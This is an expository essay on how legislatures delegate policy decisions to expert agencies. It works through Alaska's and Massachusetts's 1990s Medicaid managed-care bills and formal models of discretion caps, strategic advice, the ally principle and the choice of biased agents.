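# The trade-off between control and competence in delegating to experts

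## What legislatures gain and risk when they delegate

In political science, delegation means that someone with the authority to make a decision lets someone else make it on their behalf. Usually a legislature passes a law and leaves an agency, such as a health department or an environmental regulator, to settle what the law will mean in practice. The main reason to delegate is that the agency's staff normally know more about the subject than legislators do. But the staff may also want something different, which is the main risk. Legislators can guard against that by writing narrower instructions, but experts who cannot act on their knowledge are not much more useful than amateurs. Much of the research on delegation is about how much of the benefit of expertise legislators lose by limiting an agency's discretion, and whether they can avoid that loss.

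In the mid-1990s, two American states made opposite choices about Medicaid, the health insurance program for people on low incomes that the states run under federal guidelines. Its costs were rising fast, and many states were moving their patients into managed care, where patients have to use designated doctors and the state no longer simply pays a fee for every service. *Legislatures and Statutory Control of Bureaucracy* (Huber, Shipan and Pfahler, 2001) used the two states' laws to illustrate a statistical study of Medicaid legislation across the states.

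Alaska's House Bill 393, *An Act Relating to managed care for recipients of medical assistance* (1996), is just over 600 words long. The legislature's stated reasons for acting were that costs had grown by an average of 13.9 percent a year over five years, and that the number of eligible people had risen from 57,251 in 1991 to 86,445 in fiscal year 1995. It required the Department of Health and Social Services to design and start at least two "innovative" pilot projects by June 30, 1997. The projects had to be in mainly urban areas, with a rural element if feasible, and the department had to involve patients, doctors and the public in the design. The legislature left nearly everything else to the department, including what kind of managed care to set up and how to pay the doctors. The department could make participation a condition of staying on Medicaid, and could decide who had to participate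 on geographical, financial, social or medical grounds, or on any others it thought relevant.

In House Bill 6107, Massachusetts legislators also authorized demonstration projects in managed care and wrote more than 3,000 words on how to run them. They specified whom the agency should enroll, and how to enroll the chronically ill, the disabled and the long-term unemployed. They set out when the agency could turn an applicant away, for instance someone with an income above 133 percent of the federal poverty level who had held non-government health insurance at any time in the previous eighteen months. They also covered where clinics should be, how to notify potential clients, and what part school clinics should play in treating children.

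It isn't obvious which legislature chose better. Massachusetts legislators could be fairly sure what they would get. Alaska's legislators had less certainty, but their department was free to fit the program to whatever it found out about the state.

### Why legislatures delegate

The papers behind the Alaska bill show how uneven the knowledge was. The Alaska Legislature's *Fiscal Note* (1996) is filed with the department's budget overview, in which officials reported that several cost-saving measures had looked promising but proved impractical. Some would have pushed patients toward more expensive services, and others would have broken federal law or cost more to administer than they saved. Officials also pointed out that Alaska had no managed-care networks from which the state could buy services. They were therefore leaning toward a model common in rural areas, in which one doctor or nurse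 practitioner provides a patient's basic care and must approve most other treatment in advance. A legislator who copied a managed-care law from a big urban state could easily have missed all of this.

Legislators can lack time as well as knowledge. Many state legislators hold part-time, poorly paid seats and earn their living elsewhere, so every week they spend on the details of a health program costs them income. Huber and colleagues give this as one reason a legislature may want to write detailed law but be unable to.

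Delegation can also help policy keep up with change. Gehlbach (2013) notes in *Delegation*, a textbook chapter on formal models, that even with substantial staff, the typical legislator may be poorly equipped to respond to fast-changing technology or economic conditions. An agency can often revise its own rule, but a legislature has to assemble a new majority to amend a statute. While the Alaska bill was pending, for example, Congress was debating whether to replace Medicaid with block grants to the states or to cap the federal contribution per person. Either reform could have made a detailed state law out of date within a year or two.

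### What they fear

Delegation also risks drift, in which policy moves away from what the legislature wants because the agency follows its own aims. People who join an environmental regulator, for example, probably care more about clean air than the average legislator does. Agency heads also tend to take their lead from the governor or president, who may belong to the other party.

Representative Norman Rokeberg, who sponsored the Alaska bill, had this kind of worry. In March 1996 he told a committee chair that the department was already pursuing managed care on its own, and that without his bill the public, the doctors, the patients and the legislature would be "left without a voice in the matter." He did not accuse the officials of incompetence. According to the Alaska Legislature papers, he wanted to make the department bring its program back as a bill the following year, but the enacted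 text asks for draft legislation only "if necessary."

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) gave the classic account of why this worry is hard to dispel. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, summarize his model of a rational bureaucracy, published posthumously in 1921/22, as a hierarchical, professional and rule-bound body of officials with specific competences. In principle, such a body serves whoever heads the state, but Weber argued that in practice the officials can come to control their political master. Whether that master is a monarch, a parliament or the voters, it is an amateur facing trained experts, and officials can increase their advantage by keeping what they know to themselves. Beetham (1997), in *Bureaucracy*, quotes Weber's remark that "the dictatorship of the official is on the advance." Weber's reason was that nobody else could handle the complex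 administrative work of a mass industrial society.

His point bears on drift because a master who knows too little cannot recognize it. When Alaska's officials reported that a cost-saving measure was impractical, legislators had few means of telling whether that was a fact about health care or the department's preference. But ignorance does harm only when the agency's aims also differ from the legislature's. Huber and colleagues describe a trustworthy agency as one that makes the choices legislators would make if they had its expertise, and a legislature with such an agency can safely remain ignorant.

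### The basic terms

Formal models of delegation reduce the problem to a few terms. Suppose a legislature wants factories to cut their emissions of some pollutant, and an environmental agency will write the rule. The legislature is the *principal*, which delegates the decision, and the agency is the *agent*, which makes it.

The *state of the world* is the set of facts that determine which policy works best. Here it is the percentage cut that would make the air safe. The agency's scientists know the exact figure, while legislators know only that it lies between 10 and 50 percent, with every value equally likely.

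An actor's *ideal point* is the outcome it likes best, drawn as a point on a line. Here the line measures how far the cut the agency orders exceeds the cut safety requires, in percentage points. The legislature's ideal point is 0, which means safe air and no needless cost to the factories. The agency's staff want a margin of safety, so their ideal point is 5. The distance between the two ideal points is the agency's *bias*, usually written *b*, so here *b* = 5.

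*Discretion* is the range of policies an agent may choose without breaking its instructions. An agency with complete discretion orders a cut of 35 percent when it finds that 30 is necessary, and 50 when it finds that 45 is necessary. Its drift is the five points by which the rule is always too strict. If the legislature instead leaves no discretion and writes a cut of 30 percent into the law, the midpoint of the range of cuts that might be necessary, it eliminates drift, but the law will miss the right figure by 10 points on average and by as many as 20. Legislators who dislike a miss in proportion to its size therefore do better to delegate, but if the agency's bias were 15 points, they would do better to write the number themselves.

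As a middle option, legislatures can set a *cap*, the highest policy the agency may choose. Suppose the cap is 40 percent. An agency that finds 38 percent necessary would like to order 43 but must stop at 40, which is two points too strict instead of five. But if the agency finds 50 percent necessary, it must still stop at 40, and the air stays unsafe even though the agency knew what was wrong. The best cap balances these two effects and can be calculated exactly in the standard models.

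Discretion is harder to measure in real statutes. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 9A*, the state legislature's current law on its MassHealth program, combines firm limits with broad permissions. The agency "shall not" end retroactive eligibility for applicants over sixty-five, but it "may" restrict which doctors patients can see and deny coverage to certain applicants who had non-government insurance in the previous eighteen months. That last provision closely resembles the one in House Bill 6107, and it lets the agency decide whether to use the power. A longer law usually leaves an agency less discretion, but some of the extra words may grant it authority.

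Caps and eligibility rules are examples of *control in advance*, which legislators impose before the agent acts. *Control afterwards* is a check on what the agent has already done. A court may strike down a pollution rule, or a committee may summon the head of the agency to a hearing. Some states have a legislative veto, which lets legislators cancel a rule an agency has adopted, and West Virginia's legislators can even amend one. Huber and colleagues argue that legislators who hold a veto have less reason to write a detailed statute. The Alaska Legislature used a little of both kinds, with a deadline for the pilots and a possible return to the legislature before the department's system took effect.

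Legislators have to write a cap before they know the state of the world. A later reviewer can look at what the agency found and can in principle approve the 50 percent cut if the evidence supports it. But the reviewer has to judge that evidence, and Weber's amateur may not be able to. The two kinds of control also overlap, since an agency that expects a veto will often adjust its rule in advance.

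### Unused and unacquired expertise

A legislature that controls an agency can lose the benefit of expertise in two ways. The agency may have *unused* expertise, meaning that it knows the right answer but isn't allowed to act on it, like the regulator that found a 50 percent cut necessary but had to stop at 40. Or the expertise may be *unacquired*, because finding the answer wasn't worth the effort to the agency.

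The example above left out the second possibility by assuming that the scientists already knew the number. In practice somebody has to install monitors, collect readings and pay analysts. Modelers call this costly effort *expertise acquisition*. If the law fixes the cut at 30 percent whatever the readings show, staff who care about clean air have little reason to spend two years on a study that cannot change the rule, and would do better to put the money into something they can influence.

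In the fall of 1995, before the legislature had taken up House Bill 393, Alaska's health department hired a contractor to go through the state's data on costs and use of services, review what other states had tried, and help draft a five-year plan. A working group met twice a month to discuss the results. The choice of a managed-care model was still largely the department's, which fits the idea that discretion makes learning worthwhile. But the case is weak evidence for that idea. The Alaska Legislature papers also show that legislators had told the department to slow cost growth and that large federal cuts were possible, so officials had good reasons to study the options even if they expected somebody else to choose among them.

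What a legislature should do depends heavily on which loss has occurred. Unused expertise is easy to recover, because once the legislature raises the cap, the agency can act the next day on a figure already in its files. If the expertise is unacquired, the same reform leaves the agency free to act but still biased and no better informed than the legislators until it has had time to learn. The agency may also decline to invest in learning if it suspects that the new freedom won't last. Unacquired expertise is also harder to notice. Legislators who ask a tightly controlled agency what it would do with more freedom may get a poor answer and conclude that they have lost nothing by limiting it. Later sections test each loss separately, because evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

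## How much discretion to give an agency that is already expert

When an agency has already done its research, the legislature only has to decide how far to let it act on the results. Limits on discretion cannot discourage the agency from learning, so legislators can lose only if the agency uses its discretion to pursue its own goals (drift) or if the limits stop it from using its expertise. Economists and political scientists use the same standard model to quantify both losses.

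### The two extremes

The legislature's best policy is θ (theta), a number that stands for the state of the world and is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Only the agency knows θ. If the policy chosen is x, the legislature's loss is (x − θ)², so a miss twice as large is four times as bad. The agency's loss is (x − θ − b)², where b is a number they both know, so the agency prefers x = θ + b.

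For the pollution rule from the previous section, −1 can stand for a necessary cut of 10 percent, 0 for 30 percent and 1 for 50 percent, so 0.1 on the scale is two percentage points. With b = 0.3, the agency wants a cut six percentage points stricter than safety requires.

A legislature that decides alone does best by setting x = 0, the middle of the range. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of width w, and policy is at the midpoint, the expected loss is w²/12, the average squared distance between policy and θ. Here w = 2, so the loss is 4/12, or about 0.333. The same formula gives most of the later figures.

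Under full discretion the agency always sets x = θ + 0.3, so policy misses by 0.3 whatever θ is, and the loss is 0.3², or 0.09. In the pollution example, the typical miss (the square root of the loss) falls from about 11.5 percentage points to 6.

### Asking for advice

Legislators could ask the agency for θ and decide for themselves, to get its knowledge without the drift, but they could not check its answer. If they believed every report, an agency that had found θ = 0.2 would report 0.5. They could subtract 0.3 from every report, but then the agency would add 0.6, and no exact figure would be credible.

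In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that an expert whose preferences differ from the decision-maker's in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in. They also showed that the advice is more informative when the two have more similar preferences.

With b = 0.3, the agency can report either "low" (θ between −1 and −0.6) or "high" (θ between −0.6 and 1). The legislature then sets policy at the midpoint of the reported interval, which is −0.8 for "low" and 0.2 for "high". The boundary has to be at −0.6 because an agency that finds exactly that value wants a policy of −0.3, halfway between the two midpoints. It prefers to say "low" at any lower θ and "high" at any higher θ, so it has no reason to lie. The agency can't give finer advice because each interval must be wider than the one below it by 4b, here 1.2, and three such intervals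 would not fit into a range 2 wide.

The agency says "low" 20 percent of the time, and the average squared miss is then 0.4²/12, or 0.013. It says "high" the other 80 percent of the time, when the average is 1.6²/12, or 0.213. The weighted average is 0.173, which is less than the loss from deciding in ignorance but nearly twice the loss under full discretion.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) makes this comparison in general and finds that a principal does better to hand over the decision than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the example here, full discretion is better whenever advice conveys any information. Even at b = 0.1, where the agency can distinguish three intervals, advice leaves a loss of 0.064 and full discretion a loss of 0.01. A legislature that keeps the decision avoids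 a systematic bias in policy but loses information, which harms it more than the bias would.

Dessein also found that a principal who delegates usually does worse by keeping a veto than by giving it up, unless the conflict with the agent is extreme. This gives legislators a reason to doubt that a veto over agency rules can only help them.

### The best cap

If the law sets a cap, x ≤ c, the cap binds whenever θ is above c − 0.3, because the agency wants θ + 0.3. Policy is then c whatever the facts are, so the legislature wants c to equal its best guess about θ given that the cap binds. That guess is the midpoint between c − 0.3 and 1. Setting c equal to (c − 0.3 + 1)/2 gives c = 0.7, and the same steps give c = 1 − b for any bias b up to 0.5. In the pollution example, the law would allow a cut of at most 44 percent.

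The cap leaves the agency free when θ is below 0.4, which happens 70 percent of the time, and the loss is then 0.09 as before. In the other 30 percent of cases, θ lies in an interval 0.6 wide and policy is at the midpoint, so the average loss is 0.6²/12, or 0.03. The expected loss is therefore 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.072. For any bias b up to 1, the expected loss is b² − (2/3)b³.

Most of the improvement therefore comes from delegating at all. Full discretion reduces the loss from 0.333 to 0.09, and the cap reduces it by only another 0.018. The cap also wastes very little of the agency's knowledge. Policy is too low only when θ is above 0.7, which happens 15 percent of the time, and those cases contribute 0.0045 to the total loss of 0.072. The rest of the loss comes from drift, which the legislature accepts because preventing it would mean using less of the agency's knowledge.

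Bengt Holmström began this line of work with *On The Theory of Delegation*, a 1980 discussion paper. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano proved in 1991 that no other mechanism in this setting does better than the best set of permitted decisions, as Anesi and Seidmann (2009) recount in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*. Setting a minimum for the agency's choices would add nothing, since this agency never wants to go too low. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran made limited discretion central to the study of Congress in *Delegating Powers* (1999).

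Anesi and Seidmann also point out that choosing a set of permitted decisions, as the cap does, is equivalent to asking for advice after promising exactly how one will respond to each possible answer. The difference between 0.173 and 0.072 is therefore due entirely to the legislature being unable to break that promise.

### More bias and more uncertainty

The same calculations for more biased agencies give the following expected losses to the legislature.

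| Arrangement | b = 0.3 | b = 0.6 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature decides alone | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Legislature asks for advice, then decides | 0.173 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Full discretion | 0.090 | 0.360 | 1.000 |
| Best cap | 0.072 (x ≤ 0.7) | 0.216 (x ≤ 0.4) | 0.333 (x ≤ 0) |

At b = 0.6, legislators choosing only between full discretion and none would decide alone, because their loss is larger under full discretion than when they decide without the agency's knowledge. Advice would not help, because no informative message is credible once b reaches 0.5. But a cap of 0.4 still lets them use a good deal of the agency's knowledge. The agency is free 40 percent of the time, at a loss of 0.36, and the cap binds the other 60 percent, at an average loss of 1.2²/12, or 0.12. The overall average loss is 0.216, about a third less than the loss from deciding alone. The cap therefore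 matters much more here than at b = 0.3, where full discretion was already nearly as good as the cap.

At b = 1 the best cap is 0. The agency now wants a policy of at least 0 whatever the facts are, so although it may choose any policy up to 0, it always chooses exactly 0, as the legislature would have done without the agency.

Discretion therefore shrinks as bias grows, which is one part of the ally principle. In this example, the agency is free to choose in a share 1 − b of all cases. The next section covers exceptions to the principle.

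Discretion also grows with the legislature's uncertainty. If θ can lie anywhere between −2 and 2 and b is still 0.3, the best cap rises to 1.7 and binds only 15 percent of the time. Anesi and Seidmann give the legislature's loss under the best cap as b² − 4b³/(3w) for any range of width w, which comes to 0.081 here. A legislature deciding alone now loses 1.333. The gain from delegating has therefore risen from 0.261 to 1.252, even though the loss under the best cap is slightly higher than the earlier 0.072, because deciding alone has become much worse.

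This second result may not hold in other models. According to Anesi and Seidmann, Holmström showed that riskier conditions call for more discretion when losses are quadratic, as they are here, but that this can fail for other kinds of loss. Anesi and Seidmann also constructed a case with three possible states, not all equally likely, in which spreading out the risk makes delegation less valuable.

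### When a cap is not the best limit

The cap's simple form depends on the assumption that θ can take any value in the range. If instead the necessary cut can only be 10, 30 or 50 percent, and the law permits only those three figures, an agency with a six-point bias picks the right figure every time and the legislature loses nothing. For example, when the agency finds 10 percent necessary, it would like 16, but it chooses 10 because 10 is closer to 16 than 30 is.

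Anesi and Seidmann proved that this works with any number of equally spaced, equally likely states if the bias is at most half the distance between neighboring states (here, ten points). With a larger bias, the best menu still has gaps but no longer works perfectly. They compare such menus to the way American judges instruct juries. A jury that suspects murder but is sure the defendant did not commit manslaughter is not allowed to settle on manslaughter as a compromise. Excluding the compromise makes the verdict depend more closely on the evidence.

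Restricting the agency to a menu of policies would give legislators control with little sacrifice, but they would have to know the few possible answers in advance. As the number of possible states grows, the gaps between options on the best menu shrink, and the menu approaches the ordinary cap.

Gaps in the range of permitted decisions can also be useful when the difference between the agency's aims and the legislature's varies with the facts. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives conditions under which the best rule is a continuous range, and shows that these hold when preferences are sufficiently aligned. But when an agency reacts too little to the facts, the legislature may do better to rule out the middle options and force it to choose between more extreme ones.

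Calculating the cap also requires the odds of each value of θ, which real legislators may not know. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who knows only the range of θ and wants the smallest possible loss in the worst case. It finds that no fixed rule does better than either full discretion or no discretion, whichever has the smaller worst-case loss. Any limit that lets the agency respond to the facts at all also leaves some state in which the principal suffers the full bias. On the scale used here, the worst-case loss is b² under full discretion and 1 under a policy fixed at 0, so full discretion is safer for any bias below 1. The cap of 0.7 has the same worst-case loss as full discretion, 0.09, so it neither helps nor harms by this standard.

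He and colleagues found that the principal can improve on this by setting the limits at random. Their best rule always allows one low default policy, always forbids a band of policies just above it, and sometimes allows a higher range with random endpoints. An agency that wants only slightly more than the default then stays with it, because the next option up is too far away. They see something similar when a dean lets a department make a standard salary offer and approves a much higher range only for an exceptional candidate. On the scale used here, their formula lowers the worst-case loss from 1 to about 0.67 at b = 1, but hardly changes it at b = 0.3. A legislature also seems unlikely to set statutory limits at random, and a fixed gap gives no better guarantee than full discretion.

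### Does delegation depend on risk aversion?

Squared losses build in an aversion to risk, because one large miss counts for more than two misses of half the size. Risk-averse legislators might delegate as a kind of insurance, accepting a small and certain drift to avoid the chance of a disaster. But Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) concluded in *Spatial Models of Delegation* that surprisingly few of the theory's results depend on risk aversion.

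The worked example supports them. If the loss is proportional to the size of the miss, the legislature loses 0.5 on average when it decides alone and 0.3 under full discretion. The best cap is still 0.7, which lowers the loss to 0.255. If the loss is instead the square root of the miss, so that large errors matter less than proportionally, the legislature loses 0.667 alone and 0.548 under full discretion. Delegation helps in both cases because an informed agency gets policy closer to the right figure, which legislators want whatever their attitude to risk.

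Bendor and Meirowitz found that many results depend instead on an assumption modelers had paid little attention to, which is that uncertainty is fixed relative to policies. In the worked example, the same unknown θ shifts the result of every policy by the same amount. Legislators may not know whether a 44 percent cut is too strict, but they know that a 38 percent cut would be exactly six points less strict. Once they learn how one policy turned out, they know how all the others would have turned out.

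### When one decision reveals everything

That assumption becomes a problem once the agency acts. Suppose the legislature grants full discretion and the agency sets policy at 0.8. Legislators know that b is 0.3, so they can subtract and learn that θ is 0.5. Only their own promise stops them from amending the law to 0.5, which would give them the benefit of the agency's knowledge without the drift. But an agency that expected this would choose its policy to influence what legislators inferred from it. Its decision would then be only another form of advice, and the loss would rise back to 0.173. The legislature can achieve the lower losses of 0.09 and 0.072 only if it can commit to leaving the law unchanged, which is difficult because legislatures can usually repeal what they have passed.

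*A Theory of Policy Expertise* (Callander 2008) traced this problem to how modelers describe expertise. They treat it as a single piece of information, and under their other assumptions this makes it "invertible", meaning that one recommendation can turn a layperson into an expert. Real experts know more than one number. For example, an environmental agency that orders a 44 percent cut may also know that at 38 percent the factories would switch to a dirtier fuel, and legislators cannot infer that from the 44 percent rule.

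Callander replaced the single number with a broader description of what experts know. In *Communication in a Complicated World*, Callander and Lambert (2016) made the same complaint about models of advice since Sobel and Crawford, and represented policy with Brownian motion, a continuous but jagged random path. Each point on the path gives the outcome of one policy. The expert knows the whole path, while a layperson knows only its general slope and how jagged it is. A layperson who sees the outcome of one policy learns something about similar policies, but less about more distant ones.

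In a simplified version of the model, suppose the agency has chosen a policy whose outcome is 0.3 above what the legislature wants. Lowering the policy by d lowers the outcome by d on average, but the actual change is uncertain, with a variance of s × d, where s measures how complex the issue is. If legislators know nothing else about how policies affect outcomes, their expected loss from lowering the policy by d is (0.3 − d)² + s × d.

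If s = 0, they amend by 0.3 and get exactly what they want, as in the standard model. If s = 0.2, the best amendment is 0.2, which moves the policy only part of the way to what they want and leaves a loss of 0.05. Once s reaches 0.6, or 2b, any amendment makes them worse off on average, so they leave the agency's decision alone and accept a loss of 0.09, even though they know the decision is biased and have the legal power to change it.

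Callander concludes from his model of delegation that imperfectly invertible expertise can solve the legislature's commitment problem, and that only sufficiently complex issues can be delegated. The only support he claims for this prediction is that it is consistent with anecdotal evidence, so it is better to treat it as a hypothesis than as an established fact about legislatures. If he is right, the effect of a legislature's power to revise an agency's decisions depends on how complex the issue is. On a simple issue, the agency knows that legislators will use whatever its decision reveals, so its discretion is worth little. On a complex issue, legislators can keep the power to intervene and still benefit from an expert decision, because intervening would be risky. The more biased the agency is, the more complex the issue must be for its decision to be safe from amendment. At a bias of b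 = 0.6, the complexity threshold doubles to 1.2.

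## Choosing an ally, and when a less loyal expert is better

Politicians have some say in who runs an agency, so a legislature doesn't have to treat the agency's bias as fixed. In the United States, the president nominates the heads of federal agencies, and the Senate has to confirm many of them. The usual advice on such choices is the ally principle. Under this principle, a principal should choose the available agent whose aims are closest to its own, and should give an agent more discretion the closer their aims are. The advice on whom to choose holds in some models where the advice on discretion fails.

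### Candidates who know equally much

Suppose two candidates to head the environmental agency would both know exactly how large a cut in emissions safety requires, but one wants to exceed it by four percentage points and the other by eight. If the legislature hires the eight-point candidate, it does best to cap cuts at 42 percent. Suppose it keeps that cap but hires the four-point candidate instead. When safety requires a 25 percent cut, the agency will order 29 percent instead of 33. When safety requires 36, it will order 40 instead of 42. Once the required cut reaches 38, both candidates would order 42. The four-point candidate is therefore never worse for the legislature and is usually better.

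The best cap is also looser for a less biased agency, as the previous section showed. For the four-point candidate, the best cap is 46 percent, which gives a typical miss of 3.7 points. The eight-point candidate's typical miss is 6.9 points under a cap of 42 percent.

Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, reviewed the standard models and found that they all favor choosing the candidate whose aims are closest to one's own, when the candidates know all the facts and differ only in their aims. The advice to give closer agents more discretion is less secure. Jo reports that John Huber and Nolan McCarty showed in 2004 that a legislature may want to give more discretion to an agency whose aims are further from its own if the agency's capacity is low, although it would still prefer an agency with closer aims.

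### How much bias a better expert may have

Candidates seldom have equal expertise, and a politician's most loyal supporters may know little about a subject such as air pollution. Bendor and Meirowitz modeled an amateur as someone who learns the state of the world with some probability *q* and otherwise knows no more than the principal. Their model can be used to calculate how much loyalty a legislature should give up for expertise.

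Suppose an unbiased amateur chooses exactly the right policy with probability *q*. Otherwise the expected loss is 1/3 on the scale used earlier, the same as when the legislature decides alone, so the overall expected loss is (1 − q)/3. An expert with bias *b* and full discretion causes a loss of b². The legislature should therefore prefer the expert as long as b is below √((1 − q)/3). If it can impose the best cap, the loss from using the expert falls to b² − (2/3)b³, and the legislature can tolerate more bias. The table gives the largest acceptable bias, with the equivalent in the pollution example in brackets.

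| Chance that the loyal amateur learns the facts | Expert has full discretion | Expert works under the best cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.58 (11.5 points) | 1.00 (20 points) |
| 50% | 0.41 (8.2 points) | 0.50 (10 points) |
| 75% | 0.29 (5.8 points) | 0.33 (6.5 points) |
| 90% | 0.18 (3.7 points) | 0.20 (3.9 points) |

An amateur who learns the right figure half the time is thus only as good as a capped expert who always wants a cut ten points too strict. The cap matters most when the expert knows much more than the amateur. When the amateur knows nearly as much, only a mildly biased expert is worth hiring, and a cap rarely constrains such an expert.

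The legislature should accept less extra bias in exchange for expertise when every candidate is biased, because the loss grows with the square of the bias. An amateur with bias *a* and full discretion adds a² to the loss, whether or not the amateur knows the facts, so the expert is better only if b² is below a² + (1 − q)/3. Suppose the amateur learns the facts 90 percent of the time (q = 0.9). If the amateur is perfectly loyal, the expert's bias may be up to 3.7 points greater. If the amateur already wants a cut six points too strict, the expert's bias may be only about one point greater.

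### When an amateur beats an equally biased expert

In these calculations, an amateur can be the better choice only by being more loyal. Anesi and Seidmann found that this result depends on what the amateur doesn't know. In their model, the amateur always learns something but can't tell certain states of the world apart.

For example, suppose the necessary cut is 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent, with equal probability, and two candidates each want to cut 12 points more than necessary. The expert can distinguish all four cases. The amateur recognizes 30 and 40 but can't tell 10 from 20. Anesi and Seidmann's formulas then give a best menu of 16, 28 and 36 percent for the expert and 17 and 37 percent for the amateur. If the candidates take the lower figure whenever two are equally attractive, they would make the following choices.

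| Necessary cut | Expert's choice | Amateur's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 17% |
| 20% | 28% | 17% |
| 30% | 36% | 37% |
| 40% | 36% | 37% |

The average squared miss is 38 with the expert and 29 with the amateur. The legislature couldn't get the same result by offering the expert the amateur's menu. An expert who found that a 20 percent cut was necessary would want 32 percent, and would choose 37 over 17. The amateur knows only that the necessary cut is 15 percent on average, so wants 27 and settles for 17.

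Anesi and Seidmann proved that with four or more equally spaced and equally likely states, some amateur outperforms the expert across a range of intermediate biases. When bias is very low, the expert is always at least as good as any amateur, and when it is very high, the legislature gains nothing by delegating to either. They also found that agents sometimes prefer to know less. For example, a defense lawyer who has to report a client's intended perjury may avoid asking detailed questions, and both may be better off.

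A legislature would struggle to apply this result, because it would need to find an official who was ignorant of exactly the right distinction, and the right distinction changes with the level of bias. The model is more useful as a warning about how to interpret evidence. If a president appoints people who know less than career officials, that doesn't show that the president traded competence for loyalty.

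The same model supports the ally principle on whom to choose but contradicts it on how much discretion to give. If the expert's bias rises from 12 points to 13, the best menu changes from 16, 28 and 36 percent to 16.5, 29.5 and 36.5. The expert still has three options, all stricter than before. The legislature has to raise the figures because the more biased expert would choose 28 percent from the old menu when only 10 was necessary. The average squared miss rises from 38 to about 47, so the legislature would still prefer the less biased expert. But it doesn't remove an option until the bias passes 15 points.

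### Agencies with a head and a staff

Most models of delegation treat an agency as one person, but a politically appointed head usually has to work with career staff whom politicians did not choose and cannot easily fire. In Jo's model, the staff write a first version of the policy, which the head can either accept or replace by spending a fixed amount of time and effort. Jo assumes that everyone in the agency knows the facts.

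Suppose the staff want a cut five points stricter than safety requires. Replacing their version takes effort, so the head will do it only if that version is more than four points away from what the head wants. A head who shares the legislature's aims exactly will therefore accept a rule that is four points too strict. If the legislature instead appoints someone who wants a cut four points weaker than safety requires, the strictest rule that head will accept is the one the legislature wants.

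Jo calls this overshooting. The legislature does best with a head who leans away from the staff, and how far depends on the staff's views and on how hard it is to overrule them. The same president might therefore sensibly appoint people with different views to different agencies. Jo also concludes that once politicians have chosen such a head, they have no reason to make it easier for the head to overrule the staff, since policy would then move toward the head's own position, which is too weak for them.

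*The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy*, published in *Economics and Politics* in 2014, also concludes that hierarchy is enough to undermine the ally principle. But the effect depends on how the head's control works. Jo considered a version in which the head sees the staff's draft only some of the time. If the head and staff are far enough apart, the staff write the rule they want and hope the head doesn't notice, and the legislature again does best with people whose preferences are closest to its own at both levels. If larger changes to the draft are instead harder for the head to make, the staff can always get exactly the policy they want, and it makes no difference whom the legislature appoints as head.

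In all of these versions, the legislature still wants the agency whose decisions will be closest to its own aims, but the views of the agency's head may predict those decisions poorly.

### Appointing someone to keep a promise

A government that doesn't trust itself may also appoint someone who disagrees with it. The economist Kenneth Rogoff made the best-known argument of this kind in 1985. A government would like people to expect low inflation, but once they do, it is tempted to create more inflation than they expect, because the surprise temporarily raises employment. People anticipate this and expect higher inflation from the start, so the government gets the inflation without the extra jobs. Rogoff proposed handing monetary policy to a "conservative" central banker, one who cares more about inflation than the government does.

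A simple version of the model shows how conservative the banker should be. Let the government's loss be π² + (y − 1)², where π is inflation in percent and y is how far employment is above its normal level, in percentage points. Each point of unexpected inflation raises y by one point. Economic shocks also move y up and down, with a standard deviation of one point, and the banker can respond to them after people have formed their expectations. The banker's own loss is π² + w(y − 1)², where w is how much the banker cares about employment. The government's expected loss is then 1 + w² + (1 + w²)/(1 + w)².

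A banker who shares the government's aims exactly (w = 1) produces average inflation of 1 percent and a loss of 2.5. One who cares only about inflation (w = 0) eliminates it but does nothing to soften the shocks, and the loss is 2. The best choice is a banker with w of about 0.31, who produces average inflation of 0.31 percent and a loss of about 1.73. The government therefore gains, up to a point, by appointing someone who disagrees with it, but only if it cannot overrule the banker later.

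The ally principle fails here because other people react to who is in charge. In the standard model, nobody outside the legislature and the agency changes their behavior when a new agent takes over. Anesi and Seidmann note that a principal may prefer a more biased agent when the agent's decision is part of a larger game, a point they credit to work by John Vickers, also from 1985.

### Disagreement as a reason to work harder

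The models so far take the agent's knowledge as given. If agents have to work to become informed, a legislature also has to consider which candidate will make the effort. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) studied an adviser who wants the same thing as the decision-maker but starts with a different opinion about the facts.

Suppose legislators think the necessary cut is between 10 and 50 percent, with an average of 30, while an adviser thinks it is between 15 and 55, with an average of 35. The adviser can put effort into a study that will settle the question. Without the study, legislators will choose 30, which the adviser thinks is five points too low on average. The adviser therefore expects an average squared error of 158, of which 133 comes from uncertainty about the right cut and 25 from the disagreement. An adviser who agreed with the legislators would expect only 133.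 Since a conclusive study reduces the error to zero in both cases, the adviser who disagrees expects to gain about 19 percent more from doing it.

Che and Kartik call this the persuasion motive. They also identify a motive to "avoid prejudice." When an adviser with a known opinion presents no evidence, the decision-maker may suspect the adviser of hiding evidence against that opinion. This gives the adviser another reason to find evidence to present.

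The suspicion is often justified, because advisers who disagree more do conceal more of what they find. But when the disagreement is slight, concealment does negligible harm compared with the benefit of the adviser's extra effort. Che and Kartik conclude that a decision-maker with a wide choice of advisers should pick one who disagrees at least a little.

Choosing an adviser who disagrees has this advantage only if the decision-maker keeps the final say. If the legislature let the adviser decide, the adviser would choose 35 without doing a study, and would expect an average squared miss of 133. The extra incentive of 25 would disappear because the adviser would have nobody to persuade. *Opinions as Incentives* extends the argument from differences of opinion to differences in aims, though to a lesser degree.

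Bias can also motivate officials who carry out policy themselves. Canice Prendergast argued in 2007 that an agency should often hire biased officials, because people who care about their work will make an effort even if their pay doesn't depend on the results. The right direction for the bias depends on the job. Social workers may do better work if they favor their clients more than the public does, and tax inspectors may do better work if they are somewhat hostile to taxpayers. Prendergast warned that an agency can't rely on only the right people applying, because the same job may attract both the applicants it most wants and those it least wants.

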